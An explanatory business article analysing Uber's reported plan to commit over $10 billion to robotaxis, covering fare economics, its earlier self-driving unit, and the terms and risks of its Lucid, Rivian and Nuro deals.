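# Uber's plan to invest over $10 billion in robotaxis

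## Why does a company that owns almost no cars want robotaxis?

Uber runs an app through which people in more than 70 countries order rides and meals. Riders pay Uber, but the drivers are self-employed, and each car belongs to its driver or to a firm that rents it out. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber's customers took 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and spent $59.8 billion, according to *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. About 215 million people use the app each month.

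In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Uber would invest more than $10 billion in robotaxis. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself, with or without a person on board who can take over. The wider term, autonomous vehicle or AV, covers anything that can drive itself, including trucks. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, described the plan as a shift away from relying on cars that drivers own. The shift seems odd because Uber built its business on other people's cars and had already spent five years trying to make self-driving cars before giving up.

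### Where a $20 fare goes

Suppose a rider pays $20 for a trip. Uber's software quotes the rider that fare and offers the driver a separate amount, setting both anew for each trip. Uber switched to this system, which it calls upfront pricing, in 2022. Because drivers don't get a fixed share of the fare, the split of a typical $20 ride has to be estimated from averages.

The most useful figures come from Gridwise, a firm that analyses drivers' own trip records. In its *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*, riders paid an average of $24.62 per Uber ride, of which Uber's platform fee was $5.30, or 21.5%. On a $20 ride, that share would be about $4.30. Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* estimates that insurance takes another 21% of what riders pay, or about $4.20. The driver gets the remaining $11.50 or so, less any tolls, airport charges and city fees. This split is rough because the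 insurance figure averages Uber with Lyft, its main American rival.

Uber arranges the insurance because every US state requires commercial cover for work on a ride app. An ordinary personal policy does not cover this work, as Uber explains to its drivers. The driver pays for nearly everything else. A gig driver is self-employed, uses their own or a rented car, and is paid by the trip, though courts and legislators in many places are still arguing over whether "self-employed" is the right word. The $11.50 has to cover fuel, repairs, a personal insurance policy, income tax and the car itself, which loses value with every mile. When fuel prices rose in early 2026, a full-time driver faced $20 to $30 a week in extra costs, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Gas Report* (2026). The platforms offered some relief, but in the last days of March only 17.4% of couriers on Uber Eats, Uber's meal-delivery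 service, received any.

How much of each fare Uber keeps is disputed, and much of the dispute is over whether to count insurance as part of Uber's share. Uber says it kept 21% of the average fare in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers, put the figure at 42% in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), up from 32% before upfront pricing. Gridwise's fee and insurance shares add up to 42.5%. The periods and samples differ, so the match with NELP's figure may be partly luck, but Uber and NELP could well be describing much the same fare, with only NELP counting insurance in Uber's share.

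NELP still has a fair complaint about Uber's method. Its *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) reproduced a pay statement that gave 45% of fares to the driver, 17% to Uber and 38% to taxes and "operational expenses". Uber had subtracted its own expenses before stating its share, but hadn't done the same for the driver. Some of the insurance money also goes to Aleka, a captive insurer (one that a company sets up to cover its own risks), according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*.

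Other estimates of the split are closer to NELP's than to Uber's. Consumer Reports had volunteers book rides with a selected group of drivers in Portland, Oregon, then compared the riders' receipts with the drivers'. It found that Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of each fare, though Portland has minimum pay levels and city fees that other places lack. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied nine years of records from only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, but the records covered about 50,000 trips. He found that the gap between what riders paid and what drivers earned began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut payouts, and grew sharply after Uber introduced upfront pricing. Uber disputes his numbers. An older study by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated Uber's fees at about a third of what passengers paid.

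Robotaxis are meant to remove a very large cost, the driver's pay, from the fare, so it also matters who keeps the saving. California recently lowered the insurance that ride companies must carry against uninsured motorists, and insurance costs per ride in the western US fell by 20.6% in a year. Riders did not see the saving in their fares. Over the same period, their prices in the region rose 3.4% and platform fees rose 29.1%, according to Gridwise data reported in *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (Ismail, 2026). These figures cover only one region in one year, and other costs were changing too.

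### A business without cars

Uber counts the whole $20 as gross bookings, which is what customers pay through its app before drivers, couriers and merchants receive their share. The total includes taxes and tolls but not tips. Gross bookings were $193.5 billion in 2025, according to Uber's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies. Revenue was only $52.0 billion, because in most places Uber treats itself as an agent and records only what is left after paying the driver. Under this approach, insurance is one of Uber's costs, which is closer to NELP's method than to the pay statement's. Operating profit was $5.6 billion, or about 58 cents per $20 of gross bookings, averaged across rides, deliveries and freight.

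The margin is thin, but Uber needs very little capital to earn it. In 2025 customers paid $193.5 billion through Uber, while the company spent only about $336 million on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, meaning cash from operations less that spending, was nearly $9.8 billion. The 9.7 million people who drove or delivered for Uber in a typical month at the end of that year supplied their own vehicles.

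Uber has an asset-light model, in which it runs the marketplace while others own the cars and bear their costs. This has suited the company from the beginning. The founders launched "UberCab" in 2009, and the app went live in the San Francisco Bay Area a year later with a small fleet of licensed black-car drivers, according to Philip Svensson's history of the company. Fares started at roughly double those of a taxi and fell as more drivers joined. To grow in a new city, Uber had to spend money on bonuses and advertising to attract drivers, but it did not have to buy them cars. When few people want rides, drivers still have to make their car loan payments, and Uber does not bear that cost.

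Even spread over several years, a plan to spend over $10 billion is large compared with $336 million a year. The attraction is saving the $11.50 that goes to the driver, the largest part of the fare. Uber has to pay it on every trip, at a rate high enough to keep drivers working. Without a driver, that money could cover the car, its upkeep and its electricity, with some left over if the car is busy enough. But someone other than the driver would then have to own the car.

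### The first attempt, 2015 to 2020

Engineers grade automated driving from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, a professional body. At Level 2, the grade of many driver-assistance systems now on sale, the car steers and brakes but a human has to watch the road throughout. The robotaxi business depends on Level 4, at which a car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions, such as certain mapped streets in reasonable weather. Outside those limits, the car should not drive itself. While a company is still finding out whether its system is good enough, it usually puts a safety operator in the car who can take over.

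In 2015 Uber founded a research unit, later called the Advanced Technologies Group, by hiring robotics experts. According to S&P Global Mobility, a car industry research firm, Uber wanted to build its own self-driving system to replace human drivers, cut costs and lead the market.

The first serious trouble came in February 2017, when Waymo, a self-driving competitor that grew out of a Google project, sued Uber over trade secrets. Waymo alleged that Anthony Levandowski, one of Google's leading self-driving engineers, had downloaded some 14,000 confidential files before he left to start Otto, which Uber bought in 2016. The case went to trial in February 2018, and the two sides settled within days. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential technology out of its cars, but denied ever having used it.

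About five weeks later, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The following year, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber for poor supervision of its operators. Safety operators have to keep watching to prevent crashes, which is tedious when the car rarely makes mistakes.

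Uber suspended its road tests after the crash but cautiously returned to public roads before the year was out. In 2019, its self-driving unit raised $1 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, the carmaker Toyota and the parts maker Denso. Investors do not usually put that much money into a programme they expect to close, so Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* is too quick to attribute Uber's exit from self-driving to the crash. S&P Global Mobility lists heavy financial losses alongside the death and the scrutiny that followed, and the timing suggests that the losses mattered a good deal.

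In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with a 26% stake, so although the deal is usually called a sale, Uber in effect paid Aurora to continue the work. Uber recorded a gain of $629 million on the stake in 2024 and a loss of $802 million in 2025, both unrelated to carrying passengers.

After that, Uber looked for partners to supply self-driving cars while it supplied the riders. By early 2026 it had agreements with more than 25 companies in freight, delivery and robotaxis, according to S&P Global Mobility. They included China's Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, as well as Waymo, despite its history with Uber. Uber kept its asset-light model, with robotaxi companies taking the place of gig drivers. The partners bore most of the expense and risk of developing the technology.

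This arrangement is vulnerable because a robotaxi company is in a much stronger position than a gig driver. A person with one car needs somebody's app to find passengers, but a company with a thousand cars can build its own and may not need Uber. Waymo had already built one, and by April 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. In its annual report that February, Uber named Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as likely competitors. It warned investors that partners might take their cars off its app and that rivals without drivers to pay might charge substantially less. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more optimistic in Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), given the same month. He said that self-driving cars accounted for just 0.1% of the world's ride-hailing trips, and that Uber's own trips were growing faster in San Francisco, where several robotaxi companies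 were already operating without Uber, than in the rest of the country. The threat may be real and still be years from doing much damage, but Uber did not plan to wait. In the same remarks, its incoming finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that the company meant to "remain asset-light" in the long term but might buy some of the cars itself in the first years.

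## What is the $10 billion, and who says so?

On 15 April 2026, two months after Krishnamurthy's remarks, the Financial Times reported that Uber was on track to spend more than $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets and more than $2.5 billion on stakes in other companies over the next few years. The newspaper calculated the total itself, using analysts' estimates and information from people familiar with the deals, according to Reuters' report on the story, *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*. Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper's story, and Uber did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

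The $2.5 billion for stakes is easier to check, because Uber had announced the size of some of its investments. It had agreed to put up to $1.25 billion into Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, and in April it raised its commitment to another, Lucid, to $500 million, as the news site Catenaa reported. If both count as stakes, they total up to $1.75 billion, leaving about $750 million for Uber's many other partners. The fleet figure is harder to check, because an outsider has to estimate what each car will cost several years from now and how many of the optional cars Uber will take.

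The total also depends on whether Uber's partners meet milestones, which are conditions, such as a technical test or a launch, that a partner must meet before Uber pays the next sum. Reuters wrote at the start of its story that Uber "has committed" the money, but explained further down that the agreements were contingent on these milestones. If a partner never gets its cars working, Uber can presumably keep much of the money it had set aside for that partner.

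In Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published three weeks later, Krishnamurthy neither repeated nor disputed the $10 billion figure. He said Uber was investing in self-driving companies, carmakers and infrastructure, and that more of the money would go to carmakers and infrastructure as its partners' cars approached Level 4. He also described Uber's vehicle commitments as "flexible and transferable", meaning Uber could pass them to fleet or financial partners over time.

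### Uber's own total

Uber gave its own total on 5 August, when Khosrowshahi said in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that Uber expected "to commit over $10 billion of capital over the coming years" through equity investments, infrastructure and vehicle offtake commitments. An offtake commitment is a promise to buy a set number of vehicles, which gives a carmaker some assurance that it can sell what it builds. For comparison, Uber's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $10.1 billion.

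An analyst asked about the sum later that day, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Krishnamurthy said the spending would run over several years and that Uber had already announced most of it in its partnerships of the past year or so. The August figure was therefore mainly a total of existing deals, and adding Rivian's $1.25 billion to it would probably count the same money twice.

Krishnamurthy divided the money into two categories. One is investment in companies that develop self-driving software. Uber typically buys shares in them, subject to milestones. In return, it sees the partner's development plans and gets priority access to the cars when they are ready. He said that for every dollar Uber had invested so far, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. That outside money isn't part of the $10 billion, and it's unclear how much of it Uber's backing attracted,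 since some of those investors might have invested anyway.

The other category is money to get cars onto the road. Uber would use its own balance sheet to support fleet operations, real estate and carmakers that want a purchase commitment before they go ahead. The kind of commitment is uncertain because the transcriber could not make out the word Krishnamurthy used. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a summary of the call on an investment site, gives it as "take-or-pay". Under take-or-pay terms, a buyer owes money even if it does not take the goods. That could be expensive for Uber if the cars arrived before the software was ready, or if a city refused to license them.

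Take-or-pay seems hard to reconcile with "flexible and transferable", though both descriptions could be accurate. Uber might be able to transfer an order to another buyer but still be liable if nobody wants it. The evidence for "take-or-pay" is weak because the term appears in one site's summary but not in the official transcript, and only the contracts would settle the question.

Uber's stake in the carmaker Lucid doesn't fit neatly into either category. Uber's AV Labs team is also sending out hundreds of cars with sensors to collect driving data for its partners. Khosrowshahi mentioned AV Labs straight after the $10 billion but did not say whether the total covered it.

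The August figure broadly supports the Financial Times. It is the same size, and if Uber had already announced most of the deals, reporters could have added up many of them in April. But Uber's total includes infrastructure, which Reuters does not list among the items in the newspaper's sum, and Uber had announced further deployments since April. Uber has also not endorsed the newspaper's estimate that $7.5 billion of the $10 billion is for cars. It gave no split in August, and *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a report by the French financial site ABC Bourse on the results Uber published on 4 November, does not give one either.

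### How much has Uber paid?

The $10 billion that Uber "is spending" combines money at very different stages. For example, Uber plans to invest $1.25 billion in Rivian. It has committed an initial $300 million, according to Catenaa, while the other $950 million depends on Rivian's progress with self-driving. Uber may not have paid even the $300 million yet, since companies often sign a deal some time before they close it.

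Uber may be able to pass on some of its car orders to other companies. For example, if it ordered 1,000 cars at $75,000 each, it would commit $75 million. If a leasing company took over half the order before delivery, Uber would pay $37.5 million, and its app might still get all 1,000 cars. Uber said in August that it was looking at ways to bring in outside investors, so it could eventually pay well under $10 billion. It could also pay more, because "over $10 billion" sets no upper limit.

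Uber's accounts don't show how much it has paid so far, but they give some indication. Uber's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, lists payments of $332 million for stakes in private companies and $187 million for notes, a form of loan, in the first three months of 2026. The total of $519 million was up from $219 million a year earlier. Uber can turn some of its loans into shares after certain agreed events, which would suit a deal with milestones.

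These payments cover the whole company, though, and some may have nothing to do with robotaxis. They also exclude shares in listed companies such as Lucid, which Uber would record under marketable securities, a category that also includes billions of dollars of bonds. At the end of March, Uber valued its private stakes at $1.8 billion, excluding its stake in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. That figure also covers a mixture of businesses, and current values can differ considerably from what Uber paid.

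Uber's accounts show that in the three months to the end of March it spent $65 million on property and equipment of every kind, less than it had spent a year earlier, and $3.0 billion on buying back its own shares. At $75,000 each, $65 million would pay for fewer than 900 cars even if Uber had bought nothing else. It might have leased vehicles or paid deposits to carmakers, which would appear elsewhere in the accounts. Its new lease obligations rose to $418 million from $45 million a year earlier, although those could be for offices. Still, it seems safe to say that Uber had not bought a large robotaxi fleet by the end of March.

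Uber's note on commitments and contingencies in the same report covers lawsuits, tax disputes and indemnities, but lists no robotaxi orders. The omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies condense their quarterly accounts and an order that depends on future milestones might not belong in that note.

Uber valued its investments at $12.5 billion at the end of June, up from $8.1 billion three months earlier, but the increase doesn't show how much it spent on robotaxis. During that quarter, Uber put about $4 billion into Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery company that it agreed to buy soon afterwards, and recorded a net gain of $1.6 billion from revaluing its stakes. On the call, Krishnamurthy promised investors more detail on profits and cash as the cars came closer to deployment.

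### Whose 120,000 cars?

In August, Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber's partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years. Some press reports described Uber itself as paying for these vehicles. The headline of TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) combines three figures that Uber had given separately. Uber expected to have robotaxis in up to 15 cities by the end of 2026, but it had not suggested that 120,000 of them would operate in those cities.

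Uber won't necessarily buy the cars that partners commit to its network. Khosrowshahi expects some self-driving companies to run their own apps and also connect their cars to Uber, so that the cars spend less time empty. Uber might pay nothing towards those cars.

Krishnamurthy made the position less clear on the call. He spoke of 120,000 vehicle commitments that "we are looking to deliver", and gave "a lot of that" as an example of Uber's spending on infrastructure and carmakers. This suggests that Uber will commit its own money or credit to many of the cars. Longport went further and called all 120,000 a procurement. The written and spoken versions can both be true, because a carmaker can promise to build cars for Uber's network while Uber promises to buy them. Most likely, Uber will commit its own money or credit to a large but unknown share of the 120,000, and other companies will pay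 for the rest.

It is also unclear how firm the figure of 120,000 cars is. Catenaa reported that Uber and its fleet partners plan to buy 10,000 Rivians and have an option to buy 40,000 more in 2030. If the 120,000 includes those 40,000, the buyers may decide not to order a third of the total.

On the August call, Khosrowshahi put the price of the Lucid car at $70,000 to $80,000. The table shows what all 120,000 vehicles would cost in that range, and at the lower price at which the Financial Times's $7.5 billion would just cover them.

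| Average price per car | Cost of 120,000 cars | Cars that $7.5 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $62,500 | $7.5 billion | 120,000 |
| $70,000 | $8.4 billion | about 107,000 |
| $75,000 | $9.0 billion | 100,000 |
| $80,000 | $9.6 billion | about 94,000 |

Buying all 120,000 cars at $75,000 each would cost $9 billion, leaving only $1 billion of a $10 billion budget. The Financial Times put the equity stakes alone at more than $2.5 billion. Uber would therefore need more than $11.5 billion, before paying for depots or chargers.

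This is only weak evidence against the idea that Uber will buy every car, because a total of $11.5 billion is still "over $10 billion". The price is also for one model, and Uber expects others, including a mid-size Lucid and the Rivian, to be cheaper. The average would not have to fall far to reach $62,500. But Khosrowshahi did not say whether his price included the sensors and computers that let the car drive itself, and if it didn't, the total would be higher. Lenders or fleet companies might also pay for most of each car, in which case Uber could support all 120,000 with far less than $9 billion. The figures rule out only the possibility that Uber pays full Lucid prices for 120,000 cars and keeps its total close to $10 billion.

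If Uber ever spends $7.5 billion on vehicles, the Financial Times's figure for fleets, it will probably spend most of it after 2027. In November, Khosrowshahi said he expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse. Even if Uber bought 2,000 cars itself at $75,000 each, they would cost $150 million, or 2% of the $7.5 billion. Uber may also spend money before then on depots, deposits and cars that still carry safety operators.

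## What has Uber promised each partner?

Uber has mainly promised to buy shares in its partners and order their cars. Its agreement with Lucid, signed on 16 July 2025, is the easiest to examine because Lucid gave investors a copy in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that a listed American company files after an important event. Lucid blacked out the price and many other terms, but the rest shows a good deal about how Uber shares the risk with a partner.

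### How a typical deal works

Uber usually begins by agreeing to buy shares in the partner. It can pay soon after signing, as it did with Lucid, or in stages. *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026) reports that Uber's payments to Rivian will run up to 2031, and that most depend on Rivian reaching self-driving milestones by specific dates. Suppose one milestone were to carry passengers in two cities without a driver by the end of 2028. Uber would buy the next block of shares if Rivian met that deadline, but otherwise could keep its money or ask for better terms.

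The carmaker then has to turn an ordinary car into a robotaxi. It adds the sensors and computers that the self-driving company specifies, then builds and tests prototypes. The carmaker spends this money long before it sells any robotaxis, and Uber's commitment to buy them makes the expense easier to justify. Uber's share purchase can also help pay for the work. Uber had agreed to buy Lucid's robotaxi, and Lucid planned to spend Uber's first $300 million on engineering and building it and on general corporate purposes.

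Once production starts, Uber orders the cars itself or has a fleet operator (a company that stores, charges, cleans and repairs robotaxis) do so. Under the Lucid contract, cars bought by Uber's chosen fleet operators count towards Uber's minimum, which is probably part of what Krishnamurthy meant by "flexible and transferable" commitments. Uber can't transfer the whole contract to another company without Lucid's written consent, but Lucid can't unreasonably refuse.

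In return, Uber gets early or exclusive access to the cars and can closely monitor the partner's progress. Uber and Lucid each appoint two people to a committee that meets at least once a month and can review the budget and the car's development costs. O'Melveny, the law firm that advised Lucid on its 2026 deal with Uber, says the cars are designed exclusively for Uber's robotaxi service.

Uber isn't Lucid's only robotaxi customer. In September 2026, Lucid agreed to develop robotaxis with Bolt, a European rival of Uber. Bolt plans to deploy at least 25,000 of them, according to *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026). Lucid's contract with Uber has a section on exclusivity, but Lucid blacked out what it must not do and for how long.

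If a partner fails, Uber can keep the instalments it has not yet paid, and its duty to buy cars may lapse. But it could lose most of what it paid for its shares in the partner, and it would be short of robotaxis while Waymo and other rivals kept expanding. If Uber fails to buy, the carmaker will have spent its engineering budget on a car designed for one customer. A self-driving company would lose Uber's next investment and a large supply of passengers, but it could still take its software to another app.

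### What the Lucid contract commits Uber to

Under the July 2025 contract, Uber and its fleet operators agreed to buy at least 20,000 robotaxi versions of the Gravity, Lucid's large electric SUV. Nuro, a start-up, supplies the self-driving software. Lucid aimed to start production in late 2026, and Uber then has six years to take the cars. Lucid later announced that Uber had also invested $300 million in the company. That bought about 5% of Lucid and made Uber its second-largest shareholder, according to Capital Brief, a business news site. The largest is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which invests Saudi Arabia's state wealth.

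The Financial Times estimated that the order was worth roughly $2 billion, including Nuro's sensors, according to Capital Brief. That comes to about $100,000 per car, well above the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave in August 2026. He may have left out the sensors, or Lucid may have found ways to build the car more cheaply. The price formula in the contract would settle this, but Lucid blacked it out.

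Uber's minimum applies only if Lucid keeps making the ordinary Gravity, meets certain quality thresholds and fills orders for the robotaxi on time.

Lucid may also stop making the robotaxi if it stops making the ordinary Gravity, which it can do whenever it chooses. It would have to warn Uber in advance and, if Uber asked, negotiate in good faith to keep production going. If Lucid couldn't keep production going, and Uber had not yet bought its 20,000 cars and did not expect to in time, Uber's minimum purchase commitment would lapse. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that the order had "kind of guaranteed volume", but the terms seem to guarantee Uber's demand better than Lucid's supply.

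It is less clear what happens if Lucid builds a good car and Nuro's software doesn't work. The conditions Lucid listed for investors all concern its own performance. Lucid is responsible for the approvals needed to sell the car and let a person drive it, and Uber and Nuro for permission to let it drive itself. Uber may also reduce its minimum in two situations that Lucid blacked out, and a failure by Nuro could be one of them. If it isn't, Uber might have to buy thousands of expensive SUVs that still need drivers. It could resell them or rent them to people who drive for Uber, probably at a loss.

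The published contract also doesn't show whether Uber's commitments are "take-or-pay", a term used in one summary of the August call. Uber "will purchase" at least 20,000 cars, and the contract provides for binding forecasts of its orders, but the ordering terms are in an appendix that Lucid blacked out entirely. If Uber bought only 5,000 cars, it might owe Lucid the price of the other 15,000, a smaller penalty, or whatever damages Lucid could prove.

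Any such dispute would go to the joint committee, then to a senior executive at each company, and finally to a private arbitrator in San Francisco. The arbitrator can award only money, so Uber could not use arbitration to make Lucid build the cars. Lucid blacked out the contract's limits on damages. Either company may also end the contract if the other goes bankrupt or fails to fix a serious breach.

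Some smaller terms, on recalls and warranties, could matter a great deal once the cars are working. Only Lucid can decide whether to recall the cars, and it pays for the repairs, but the owner loses income while a car is in the workshop. Lucid's standard warranty covers most of the car for four years or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first. A robotaxi driving 150 miles a day would reach the mileage limit in about eleven months. Uber and Lucid changed the standard warranty for these cars, but Lucid also blacked out the two pages of changes.

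### From 20,000 cars to 35,000

Uber and Lucid signed another contract on 14 April 2026, the day before the Financial Times published its $10 billion estimate. Uber and its fleet operators agreed to buy at least 25,000 robotaxi versions of a mid-size Lucid over six years, with production due to start in late 2028, according to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Uber agreed to buy another $200 million of Lucid shares, which took its total investment in the company to $500 million.

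The companies gave the new total as 35,000 cars, although the 20,000 Gravities Uber had already promised to buy and the 25,000 mid-size cars add up to 45,000. The Gravity contract let Uber count other purchases toward up to 10,000 of those Gravities, and the April deal used this option. Uber probably now has to take 10,000 Gravities and 25,000 mid-size cars. So Uber raised its total commitment by 15,000 cars but halved its minimum for the Gravity, which Lucid was already making. More than 70% of the order now depends on the mid-size car, which Lucid has not yet launched.

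The switch makes sense for Uber if the mid-size car is cheaper by as much as Khosrowshahi hopes, and it also postpones much of the spending. The mid-size order has conditions like the Gravity's: Lucid must keep making the ordinary version, meet quality thresholds and deliver on time. Lucid also needs the relevant permits for cars sold outside the United States.

Uber took more risk with its Lucid shares than with its orders. It bought the shares outright, whereas it can withhold later instalments from Rivian. With certain exceptions, Uber can't sell either block of Lucid shares for 18 months after buying it, so it has to keep the April shares until about October 2027 unless Lucid agrees to an earlier sale. PIF invested $550 million at the same time, but on safer terms. Its preferred shares earn a 9% annual dividend, which Lucid adds to their value instead of paying in cash, and they rank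 ahead of Uber's ordinary shares if Lucid goes into liquidation. PIF had also agreed to lend Lucid up to about $2.5 billion, and lenders are repaid before all shareholders.

### Rivian, Nuro and the smaller deals

The Rivian deal, which the companies announced in March 2026, is nominally larger but gives Uber more choice. The first 10,000 cars will be robotaxi versions of the R2, which is smaller and cheaper than Rivian's earlier models. The other 40,000 are optional, so Uber can see how well the early cars work before deciding on the rest. The companies plan to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by 2031.

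Rivian is designing the car, its computer and the self-driving software together, whereas Lucid depends on Nuro for the software. Khosrowshahi said he liked the Rivian arrangement because one company controls all the parts. That should mean fewer arguments over whose component is at fault. But if Rivian's software falls behind, Uber can't easily put another company's system into the car. Uber has some protection because it can hold back most of its investment if Rivian misses the dated milestones.

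Uber agreed to invest in Nuro when it made its original deal with Lucid. Neither company disclosed the amount. Capital Brief reported that Uber would get a seat on Nuro's board, and in June 2026 press reports put Uber's commitment near $500 million. If that is right, Uber has promised up to about $2.25 billion to Lucid, Nuro and Rivian together. This would account for most of the $2.5 billion or more that the Financial Times estimated for stakes, if the newspaper used a similar figure for Nuro.

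Uber has many more partners, and it seems to be offering some of them mainly access to passengers rather than money. On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi listed launches with six other companies but gave no investment or number of cars for any of them. One of the six is Zoox, which Uber had named as a likely competitor six months earlier. The table compares these plans with the three large deals. A dash means he gave no figure or condition when he listed the launches.

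| Partner | Money from Uber | Vehicles | Main conditions | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid (US carmaker) | $500 million for shares | At least 35,000 | Lucid keeps making the ordinary models, meets quality thresholds and delivers on time | Gravity production due to start in late 2026, mid-size in late 2028 |
| Nuro (US self-driving software) | Reportedly near $500 million | Supplies the software for Lucid's cars | Milestones are typical of Uber's software investments | Launch with Lucid planned for late 2026 |
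| Rivian (US carmaker) | Up to $1.25 billion, with $300 million first | 10,000, and an option on 40,000 more | Self-driving milestones by set dates; regulatory approval for the first $300 million | First cities in 2028, 25 cities by 2031 |
| Nvidia (US chipmaker) | – | – | – | Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, 28 cities by 2028 |
| Wayve (UK self-driving software) | – | – | – | London and Tokyo by the end of 2026 |
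| Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) | – | – | – | Las Vegas by the end of 2026 |
| Baidu (Chinese technology company) | – | – | – | London by the end of 2026 |
| Pony.ai (China) and Verne (Croatia) | – | – | – | Zagreb by the end of 2026 |

Uber also has agreements with WeRide and Avride, which develop self-driving systems, and with the carmaker Stellantis.

The Lucid and Rivian deals could supply up to 85,000 of the 120,000 vehicles that Uber counted in August, leaving 35,000 for other partners to supply. If Uber's count excluded Rivian's 40,000 optional cars, other partners must have committed about 75,000. Either way, Lucid's 35,000 vehicles make up almost 30% of the total and are the largest firm order that Uber has described, so Lucid's difficulties in 2026 matter to the whole plan.

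### Can Lucid build the cars?

Lucid was in trouble within months of the April deal. In June it cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory and laid off 18% of its workers, its second round of layoffs that year, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Lays Off 18% Of Its Workers And Cuts Production*. In August its new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, admitted that "we have disappointed on several fronts", De Lombaerde (2026) reported in *Lucid Eyes Massive Cost Cuts, Operational Reset*. Napoli also postponed the company's first mid-size model.

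According to *Lucid 重整运营*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), Lucid planned to save $1.4 billion in 2026, much of it by building fewer cars, and to cut about $500 million from its capital spending. The company also conceded that it had rushed cars to market and been slow to fix the quality problems that owners then faced. Napoli's team promised not to launch the mid-size model, called the Cosmos, until it met every requirement. That will delay Uber's cars, but it may also make them better, which matters because a fault that annoys a private owner would cost a fleet operator money every day.

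Lucid, a small manufacturer, built 2,954 cars in the third quarter of 2026, 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 robotaxis would take about ten months of its entire output, and 35,000 would take almost three years. But Lucid was deliberately building fewer cars than it sold to reduce excess stock. It could also bring back an idle shift at the factory, so factory capacity shouldn't be the main problem, at least for the Gravity.

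Poor organisation could make it hard for Lucid to supply Uber's robotaxis. After a disappointing third quarter, in which Lucid delivered 3,806 cars, its chief executive said the company had not known where its own cars were (Dent, 2026, *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*). Supplying fleets in many cities as depots open and permits arrive will be harder.

The most serious difficulty is that Lucid's money is expected to run out about a year before its mid-size robotaxi is due. In November, Lucid (2026) announced that it had used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter and that a larger PIF loan had added $1.75 billion, raising its cash and available credit to $3.75 billion. This should last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Lucid hopes to launch the ordinary mid-size car in the second half of that year,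 when its factory in Saudi Arabia should be ready. The robotaxi version isn't due until late 2028, and Lucid set that target before it announced the delay. Unless the new car sells very well quickly, Lucid will need more money before it can build the first of Uber's 25,000 mid-size cars.

*Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the Bolt deal depends on the same delayed mid-size platform. The deal could help, because a second large customer gives Lucid more reason to finish the platform and more sales over which to spread its cost. But if Lucid can make only a few cars at first, Uber and Bolt may compete for them.

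### Uber's answer

On the August call, an analyst asked about Lucid's ability to deliver. Khosrowshahi called Napoli's cuts tough but necessary and said Uber's order was highly strategic for Lucid. He added that Lucid's and Nuro's engineers were working together closely and that PIF, a long-term investor, was still backing Lucid.

His point about strategy seems reasonable. Lucid called the Uber robotaxi its highest priority in August, so it is unlikely to cut the programme first. But Lucid can't easily protect the robotaxi separately, because it is a modified version of the Gravity, which Lucid sells to the public. If too few people buy the ordinary Gravity, Lucid may have to stop making both. Uber's minimum order might be enough to keep the line open, but 10,000 cars over several years would be a modest volume for a car factory.

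PIF's record so far supports Khosrowshahi, since an investor that wanted to leave would be unlikely to keep increasing its loan. PIF gave Lucid this loan facility in August 2024 with a limit of $750 million. It raised the limit to about $2 billion in November 2025 and to about $2.5 billion in April 2026, when it also dropped a requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of money available. The further $1.75 billion came three months after Khosrowshahi's remarks.

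Still, PIF has not promised to pay for everything until late 2028, and it could decide that it has given Lucid enough money. Its support is also less independent than Khosrowshahi made it sound. As he mentioned, PIF is a big investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board, so it gains through both companies if Uber orders cars from Lucid and the plan succeeds. That gives PIF a good reason to keep Lucid in business, but it also makes PIF's confidence weaker evidence that Lucid is a sound choice for Uber.

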